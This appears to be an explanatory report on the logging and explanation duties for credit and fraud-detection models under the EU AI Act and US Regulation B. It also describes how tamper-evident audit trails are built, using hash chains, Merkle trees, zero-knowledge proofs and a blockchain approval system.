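Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes certain systems for hiring, policing and credit.

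The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs should help to identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and let both the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. They should provide "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose.

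The company that provides the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for deployers, the EU AI Act's term for organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

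These logging duties do not guarantee that anyone could reconstruct a decision. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as the start and end of each use. For a credit model, it does not expressly require the log to contain the applicant's data, the score, the threshold or a loan officer's reason for overruling the model. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone if a complaint took a year to reach a court.

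Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*).

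According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, this right is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer had refused David after looking at his credit score, Article 86 could have helped him where the GDPR might not have.

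### The exception for fraud detection

Annex III, point 5(b), covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The entry doesn't cover the model that blocked Clara's payment, even without the exception, because that model estimates whether somebody has stolen her card, not whether she can repay a debt. The exception matters for tools closer to lending, such as the program that checked David's payslip.

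The AI Act therefore does not require logging for most banks' fraud models. Annex III is a closed list of specific uses, so FireTail is wrong about most fraud detection when it tells businesses that Article 12 applies to most of them and counts any AI that affects "finances" as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main intended purpose is detecting fraud, such as tools that look for forged identity documents or bank statements. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a narrow interpretation. But under the draft, a fraud detector stays outside the entry even if the lender then uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

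Another passage of the draft complicates David's case. If several linked systems together influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. If the payslip checker sends a warning to the lender's credit model, which then refuses the loan, this passage could bring the checker under the high-risk rules, although the earlier passage would leave it outside them.

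The most natural way to reconcile them is to treat the credit model as high-risk and a genuinely separate checker as exempt. The credit model's log might then record that the model received a warning, but not why the checker flagged the payslip. If the lender refused David because of the warning alone and never ran the credit model, there might be no high-risk system involved, in which case he could not rely on Article 86.

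### Fraud systems that could still be high-risk

The exception belongs only to the credit entry, and several kinds of fraud detection could come under the high-risk rules anyway:

- **Combined credit and fraud scores.** A single system that mainly judges whether people will repay is high-risk even if it also looks for fraud.
- **Life and health insurance.** The entry for assessing risk and setting prices has no fraud exception. A fraud feature escapes only if it is a distinct system in its own right.
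- **Money-laundering checks linked to credit.** The European Commission does not count money laundering as financial fraud, so the exception doesn't apply. These checks are normally outside the entry anyway, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness.
- **Police work.** Separate entries cover some systems that profile people during criminal investigations, and a fraud squad's model could be one of them.
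- **Monitoring employees.** The employment entry covers systems that monitor workers' behaviour. A tool that scores individual accountants for signs of embezzlement might therefore be high-risk, while one that only ranks journal entries probably would not be.

Having a person approve each result does not by itself exempt a provider from these rules. Human involvement matters only if it helps to show that the system does a narrow or preparatory task, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted even on that ground.

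The draft also shows that the Act offers little to a flagged company. The entries that refer to natural persons do not cover a system that assesses only companies, for example from their balance sheets and financial statements. The Commission's example concerns corporate credit, and an auditor's model for finding falsified accounts is even further from consumer lending. Sole traders are natural persons, but a system that scores them using only business data may still be exempt.

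The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### The new dates

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The credit entry and its fraud exception stayed the same.

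If a private lender starts using a credit model before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to that model only after its design changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so there will probably be disputes about whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

The regulation postponed the logging duties but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. However, that right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which the regulation did postpone. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet, so someone refused credit in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

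### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "our fraud model flagged you" would probably not be enough either. The lender could say "we could not verify your income" if that was the real reason.

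The duty to give reasons covers David but usually not Clara, because Regulation B generally does not treat a declined payment at the point of sale as a refusal of credit. The duty also covers companies that apply for loans, although larger ones generally have to ask for the reasons. If a lender refused the flagged company a loan because of its M-score, the company could find out which ratios had counted against it, but it has no right to the same explanation from its auditor.

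The official commentary on Regulation B also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the main reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The choice can change the answer, as with the baselines for SHAP. Suppose that David had applied to an American lender that uses three factors:

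| Factor | David's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Payslip matches employer's records | 5 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, David loses the most points on his address (15) and his payslip (13). Compared with all applicants, he loses the most on his income (25) and his address (20). Both methods are acceptable, but if the lender gives two reasons, he learns about the payslip problem only under the first.

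The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may simply give "length of residence" as a reason. This is much less than the EU's court expects, but the duty to give reasons applies whether or not a person took part in the decision.

Regulation B is stricter about records than the AI Act. For consumer loans, the lender must keep for 25 months the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the notice with the reasons. These records include the inputs to an individual decision, which neither Article 12 nor the bank supervisors' SR 26-2 expressly mentions. But Regulation B does not expressly require the lender to save the model, so an expert might have all of David's data and still be unable to recalculate his score.

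### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how lenders that use algorithms should give reasons for their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons however hard its model is to understand. A footnote added that post hoc explanations are approximations and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy. The second circular, from 2023, warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

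The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency also withdrew an advisory opinion on applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when a lender revokes existing credit. That withdrawal could matter to someone whose bank closes their credit card account after a fraud flag.

The withdrawals did not change the Act or Regulation B. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB, in its notice, did not question the content of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

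Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) says that the 2022 circular is consistent with the existing rules, but that its withdrawal suggests federal regulators will be less sceptical about AI in lending. If so, lenders have the same duty as before but less reason to expect a federal regulator to check how they meet it. The footnote is probably the biggest loss, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the real reasons but has no specific test for whether a SHAP value or any other approximation has identified them.

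### Explaining a flag to a possible fraudster

An explanation that helps an honest customer can also help a criminal. Counterfactual explanations suit the Court's test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* well, but they are also the most likely to reveal the thresholds a bank uses to detect fraud.

A lender can reduce the conflict between explaining a decision and protecting its fraud checks by limiting the detail it gives. David needs to know that the lender doubted his payslip, so that he can ask his employer to confirm it, but he doesn't need to know which feature raised the doubt. A forger who gets the same message learns that the forgery failed, but not how to improve it.

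Banks are sometimes not allowed to explain a decision at all. Anti-money-laundering laws generally forbid "tipping off", or telling customers that the bank has reported them to the authorities, and an honest answer about a frozen transfer could reveal such a report. EU law allows for this. The GDPR lets lawmakers restrict people's access to information in order to detect and prosecute crime, and Article 86 of the AI Act is subject to restrictions in other laws.

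This secrecy is easy to justify when the suspicion is right, but it also applies to an innocent customer whom a model has confused with somebody else. That customer cannot correct a mistake they do not know about, so someone independent needs to be able to check the bank's reasons on their behalf.

The private review in the Dun & Bradstreet case could also be used when information about a suspected crime must stay secret. The ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data, so it does not automatically cover this kind of secrecy, but the method would suit both. The bank would show the judge or regulator the model's inputs, the score and what the analyst did, while the customer would learn only whether the decision was lawful. The review would be useless if the bank's only record was the word "blocked".

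## How an audit trail for a model is built

To explain a flag years later, a firm has to save the relevant details while the model is in use. The earlier journal entry, which put 480,000 euros of revenue into an account the client had never used, shows what a complete record could contain.

### One complete record

All the values below are invented. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or record, and it works as a fingerprint.

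| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No. 271,904: 480,000 euros of revenue, posted 31 December 2025 | Which entry did the detector flag? |
| Source data | Ledger export of 12 January 2026, 280,000 entries, hash 9f2c… | Which version of the books did it use? |
| Feature code | Version 1.8 | How did the program turn the entry into inputs? |
| Inputs | Earlier postings to the account: 0; days to year-end: 0; amount: above 99.6% of revenue entries | What did the model receive? |
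| Model | Version 4.2, trained for this client on 13 January 2026, seed 11, hash 41b7… | Which model produced the score? |
| System | Versions of the software libraries; type of processor | What does a rerun need? |
| Score and rank | 0.97; 7th | How unusual did the entry look? |
| Threshold | 0.90, approved 5 January 2026 | Why did someone have to review it? |
| Explanation | Unused account +0.48, date +0.20, amount +0.12, starting from an average score of 0.17 | Which inputs raised the score? |
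| Explanation settings | Interventional SHAP, 1,000 comparison entries, seed 42 | How can someone recalculate the explanation? |
| Reviewer | Staff no. 3318, audit senior | Who made the decision? |
| Action | Read the contract and delivery note; accepted the entry | What did the reviewer do? |
| Reason | New customer; client opened the account for it in December; goods delivered 29 December | Why did the reviewer accept it? |
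| Times | Flagged 14 January 2026, 09:12; reviewed 15 January, 10:40 | What did the firm know, and when? |
| Previous record | Hash c03e… | Has anyone changed the log? |

The feature code version is easy to leave out of an audit trail. Version 1.8 might count an account's earlier postings over two years and version 1.9 over five, so an account that version 1.8 treats as unused could count as used in version 1.9.

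*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a general template for such records. When a person overrules a system, as the auditor did here by accepting a flagged entry, the record must have extra fields for both results, the person, the reason and the time. Nobody may edit a finished record, so if the customer returned the goods in February, the firm would add a new record that refers to the old one.

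Solozobov estimates that a full record takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes and a minimal one 200 to 500 bytes, and suggests saving full records only for risky or unusual decisions. But a minimal record omits the inputs, so nobody could use it to recalculate a score that fell just below the threshold. Saving space is unnecessary for this audit, since full records for all 280,000 entries would take up at most 5.6 gigabytes. A bank that scores 5 million card payments a month would need up to 100 gigabytes a month, which is affordable.

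### The parts that produce the record

**Data lineage** is the history of each piece of data. PROV, a common standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes this history in terms of things, activities, and the people or programs responsible. Here the input file came from a run of the feature code, which used the ledger export of 12 January. If the inputs are wrong, a reviewer can follow these links back to the step that caused the error. Solozobov notes that PROV has no specific category for people's motives, so the auditor's reason needs its own field.

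A **model registry** is similar to a bank's model inventory but also stores the model file, training data, settings and test results for each version. Training data need an entry too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes software that registers each dataset with its version, origin, number of rows and a summary of how developers prepared it. The software can also add a hash.

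**Frozen versions** are copies of the model that nobody may change. Any change to the model creates a new version number, so "4.2" always refers to the same file. A reviewer can check this with the hash in the record.

The **decision log** holds the records. The scoring program writes most fields automatically, and the auditor adds the action and the reason. The program can keep a flag open until the auditor enters a reason.

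In a **replay test**, someone loads the saved data, code and model onto a clean computer, runs the model again and compares the new score with the recorded one. A firm could do this every month for a random sample of flags, so that it discovers any missing files while the people who can replace them still work there.

### Why a replay can fail

The most common cause is probably a change in the source data. If the client corrects the ledger in February, a new export will differ from the one made on 12 January, and only a saved copy of the original export will give the same inputs.

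Random numbers are another cause. They affect retraining, if the firm has lost the model file, and they affect the explanation, because SHAP compares the entry with 1,000 others that the program drew at random.

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, point out that the usual computer arithmetic can give different results on different processors and with different compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor, even when everything else is the same. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. If a decision tree checks whether the total is above 0.6, the two results lead to different branches and perhaps very different scores. A firm should decide before the test how large a difference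 it will accept.

Continuous updating also prevents a replay if nobody saved the version that made the decision. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which deals with models that learn by trial and error, records a hash of the model before and after every update. The hashes prove the order of the versions but cannot restore a model, so the firm also has to save copies.

A replay can also appear to fail when it has succeeded. In an early version of the same system, the hash of each update included a counter and a label that had no effect on the model, so two identical runs had different hashes. Calculating the hash only from data that affected the result fixed this.

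### What developers log now

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. The researchers sampled 340 of the commands that write to a log. Of these, 249 recorded only general information, such as debugging messages, while 48 recorded training settings, 17 performance and 15 the model's weights. More than half the projects used explanation tools, but the researchers found no SHAP values in the logs.

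The results may still have been saved elsewhere. One credit-risk project wrote its fairness results to a separate file. Open-source projects may also keep poorer records than banks, which have to satisfy regulators.

The researchers then emailed 2,735 contributors to these projects and received 22 answers, 13 of them from researchers. All 22 agreed that logging performance is essential, and 19 agreed that logging for transparency and explanation is crucial. This is weak evidence of what developers think, because only 0.8% responded and the questions invited agreement. One respondent said they did not log such information because "the top-down commitment is missing", which better software would not fix.

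### Hashes and hash chains

Even a complete log is poor evidence if the people whose actions it records can rewrite it. Hashes make changes detectable. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a record of any length into a 256-bit code, and changing a single character produces a very different code.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits.

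| Record | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 × 7 + 97 = 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 97 × 7 + 95 = 774 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 74 × 7 + 91 = 609 | 09 |

Suppose someone lowers the first score to 0.57 to hide a flag. The first hash should now be 57, but the stored hash is 97. If they change the stored hash to 57, the second hash no longer matches, and correcting the whole chain changes the last hash from 09 to 49.

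With the toy formula, the intruder could also lower the second score to 0.75, which would bring the last hash back to 09. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a combination of changes with SHA-256.

An administrator who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent chain. *CLQT* (2026), a test for AI systems that manage investments, uses a hash chain and acknowledges that it does not protect against this. An administrator could also delete the newest records without breaking the links between the others.

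The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control. If an audit firm sends 09 to its regulator on Friday, the regulator will notice if the firm presents a chain ending in 49 on Monday. The right outsider depends on who is in dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logs require trust in Amazon, which is no help in a dispute with Amazon. Amazon would probably be independent enough for a dispute between an audit firm and its client.

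Speed is rarely a problem. Solozobov estimates, without having tested it, that one program could add 3 to 13 full records a second to a hash chain. At those rates, the 280,000 entries would take between 6 and 26 hours. The bank's 5 million payments a month average about two a second, which one such program could handle, but the bank would need something faster at busy times.

### Checking one record among a million

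To check the first of a million records against the latest hash in a chain, a reviewer has to recalculate a million hashes and needs all the records. A Merkle tree makes this much easier:

1. The program calculates a hash for each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and calculates a new hash for each pair.
3. It repeats step 2 until only one hash, the root, is left. The firm gives the root to an outsider.

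With four records, a reviewer who has record 3 needs only the hash of record 4 and the joint hash of records 1 and 2 to check it against the root. The reviewer hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the root.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so checking one record among a million takes 20 hashes from the tree, or 640 bytes. A court could check David's loan decision this way without seeing any other applicant's data.

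Trees with more branches have fewer levels, but checking a record takes more hashes. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) joins 32 hashes at a time and counts three hashes for checking one record among 10,000, but three is the number of levels. In an ordinary tree of this type, the reviewer needs the other 31 hashes at each level, which comes to 93 hashes for 10,000 records and 124 for a million.

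### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

Hashes can show that nobody changed a score after it entered the log, but they can't show that model 4.2 produced it. A replay can show this, but whoever runs it has to see the model and the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a bank convince an outsider that it ran a calculation correctly while keeping both secret. The bank first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model without revealing anything about that model. It then produces a proof that the result came from that model.

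Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *ExpProof*, for LIME explanations. A dishonest bank could run LIME many times and show a customer the most convenient explanation. *ExpProof* prevents this by making the bank commit in advance to its model and to a secret random number. The customer then sends a second number, and the sum of the two determines which altered copies of the case LIME uses, so neither side can choose them.

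For neural networks, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes long. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for the bank's 6,000 monthly alerts would take 150 hours of computer time, and proofs for all 5 million payments would keep about 170 computers busy all month. Producing a proof only when a customer disputes a decision is much more realistic.

Melissaris and colleagues prove that a boosted ensemble was produced by a stated training method from a particular dataset. For 100 trees trained on the records of about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection, and the two computers running it exchanged 61 gigabytes. The method replaces the usual arithmetic with a version that gives the same result on every machine, which changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point.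 A bank could reasonably run the proof once per model version. But the proof is interactive and convinces only the party that takes part in it, so the bank could not save it for a court to check years later.

A training proof would also not have exposed the 17 split fraud cases in the American accounting data, because it would have shown only that the model was correctly trained on the dataset with the split numbers.

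Such proofs still require far too much computation for the largest language models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

### A blockchain for payment approvals

Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, starts from a finance director who approves fraudulent payments and deletes the alerts. The proposed system stores its records on a blockchain, a chain of records that several computers copy and check. It also moves the approval process there:

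1. An employee requests a payment, and a boosted ensemble calculates a fraud score.
2. The system records the request, the score and the five inputs with the largest SHAP values.
3. Managers and finance staff record their approvals.
4. A program on the blockchain releases the money only when all the approvals are there.

In a simulated attack, a finance manager approved five payments worth 50,000 dollars in total, although the model had flagged all five. The manager could have deleted the warnings from an ordinary log. The blockchain system did not stop the manager from overruling the model, but auditors could still see the scores and that the same person had approved all five payments within ten minutes.

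Calculating a score took 1.2 milliseconds, and calculating the SHAP values took another 18.5. Confirmation on the blockchain took three to five seconds and limited the system to about 200 payments a minute. Wang reports a daily limit of 8,640 payments, but 200 a minute would allow 288,000 a day. On Polygon, a low-cost public network, each payment cost between 0.2 and 0.8 US cents at typical prices, compared with about 56 dollars on the main Ethereum network.

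This is fast enough for supplier invoices but too slow for a card payment that a bank has to process in 200 milliseconds. A bank could instead write card decisions to an ordinary log and publish only a Merkle root every few minutes. An insider could then tamper with the log only until the next root was published, but this design would not force every payment through the approval process.

A blockchain that the company runs alone offers no protection, because the same administrator controls every copy. Wang recommends sharing the blockchain with outside auditors and tested a version on three computers with about 8,000 simulated payments.

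### Tracing individual training cases

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that follows each case through a model's training. It records whether the case was used for training or testing, when the model processed it, and how much the case influenced other predictions. It then puts the log entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain.

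To measure influence, FG-Trac uses gradients. A case's gradient lists how the model's error on that case would change if each weight rose slightly. The influence of case *j* on case *i* is

*I* = Σ (gradient of *i*) · (gradient of *j*),

where the sum covers several saved stages of training and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In a model with two weights, gradients of (2, −1) and (3, 1) give 6 − 1 = 5, so training on one case also helps the model with the other. Gradients of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) give −4, so training on one case makes the model worse at the other.

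The tests used photographs and brain scans but no financial data.

| Data | Time per training round | With FG-Trac | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small photographs | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

Accuracy hardly changed. Prediction was as fast as before, but FG-Trac writes no logs during that step, so the result doesn't measure how much time logging live decisions would take.

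A log like this could have helped in the dispute over the American fraud model. If it had also included the labels, it would have shown that the model had trained on Delphi's earlier reports as examples of fraud before it flagged Delphi in 2003. The influence measure would not work on that model because it needs gradients, which ordinary decision trees do not provide.

### Recording approvals together with technical events

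*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a small open-source program that records technical events and human decisions in one hash chain. People can record an approval, a statement that a requirement has been met, or a waiver, which permits a temporary exception to a rule. Each of these entries includes a reason and identifies the model concerned. A bank could then require an approval in the log before any model goes into use.

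For a language model that summarises fraud alerts, the log would also record changes to the model's instructions, because these can alter the summaries even if the model stays the same. By default, the program is designed to store hashes of requests and answers instead of their text. The bank would have to keep the summaries elsewhere, since rerunning the model may not produce the same wording.

The design also partly addresses the problem of vendors who will not share their records. A vendor can give the bank a signed reference to an entry in its own log and a hash of that entry. If a court later orders the vendor to produce the entry, the hash shows whether it is the original.

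The program works, and its developers describe the extra effort as modest, but they report no measurements of speed or storage. They also caution that the order of events does not prove cause. If false alarms doubled the day after a bank changed the instructions, investigators could use the log to decide where to look, but the real cause might be a sale at a large shop.

### What an intact log can still get wrong

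| Problem | Hash chain with outside copy of the latest hash | Replay from saved files | Proof of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a record later | Detects it | Detects a changed score or input | Not its purpose |
| Another model produced the score | No help | Usually detects it | Detects it if the proof covers scoring |
| Someone used other explanation settings | No help | Detects it if the log contains the declared settings and seed | Detects it |
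| The explanation is not faithful to the model | No help | Lets an expert test it | No help |
| The source data were false | No help | No help | No help |

False source data are the most serious problem for fraud detection, because falsifying the data is often the fraud itself. If a manager removes entries before the export, the log will contain a correct hash of an incomplete ledger, so auditors still have to check that the ledger is complete.

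Someone who takes over the scoring computer can send false scores to the log. Wang suggests having several independent computers calculate each score, or using a protected area of the processor that can confirm which program ran. FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass logging. A simple check for missing records is to compare the number of payments with the number of log entries.

A stored explanation may be misleading from the start. Saving SHAP values on a blockchain prevents anyone from replacing them later, which Wang argues makes it impossible to invent a reason after the fact. But unless the firm has fixed the settings in advance, somebody could still choose a convenient method or baseline before logging the values. Five SHAP values may also leave much of the score unexplained, so the firm has to save all the inputs and the model for an expert to examine.

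### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

An audit firm may have to keep a file for years, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Removing a customer's record from a hash chain breaks the link to the next record, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

Solozobov proposes keeping personal data outside the chain, or encrypting it and later destroying the key. In the first design, the chain contains only a hash of the customer's data. When the retention period ends, the firm deletes the data from its ordinary database, and the chain stays intact.

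But a plain hash doesn't hide an identity well. FG-Trac calculates each person's code directly from their user identifier, so anyone with a list of identifiers can calculate the same codes and find the matches. Adding a long secret random number to each identifier before hashing it prevents this, provided the firm deletes that number together with the data.

The design in Wang is harder to reconcile with deletion because it puts the details of each payment request on the blockchain. If a request names an employee, nobody can remove the name later. Storing only a hash on the blockchain and the details elsewhere would solve this, but the firm would then have to protect the details from a finance director who wants to delete them early.

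Once the firm has erased David's payslip data, no expert can replay the decision to recalculate his score, although the chain can still show that a record existed and that nobody altered it. The firm therefore has to set the deletion date late enough for David to bring a complaint, and suspend deletion if he does.
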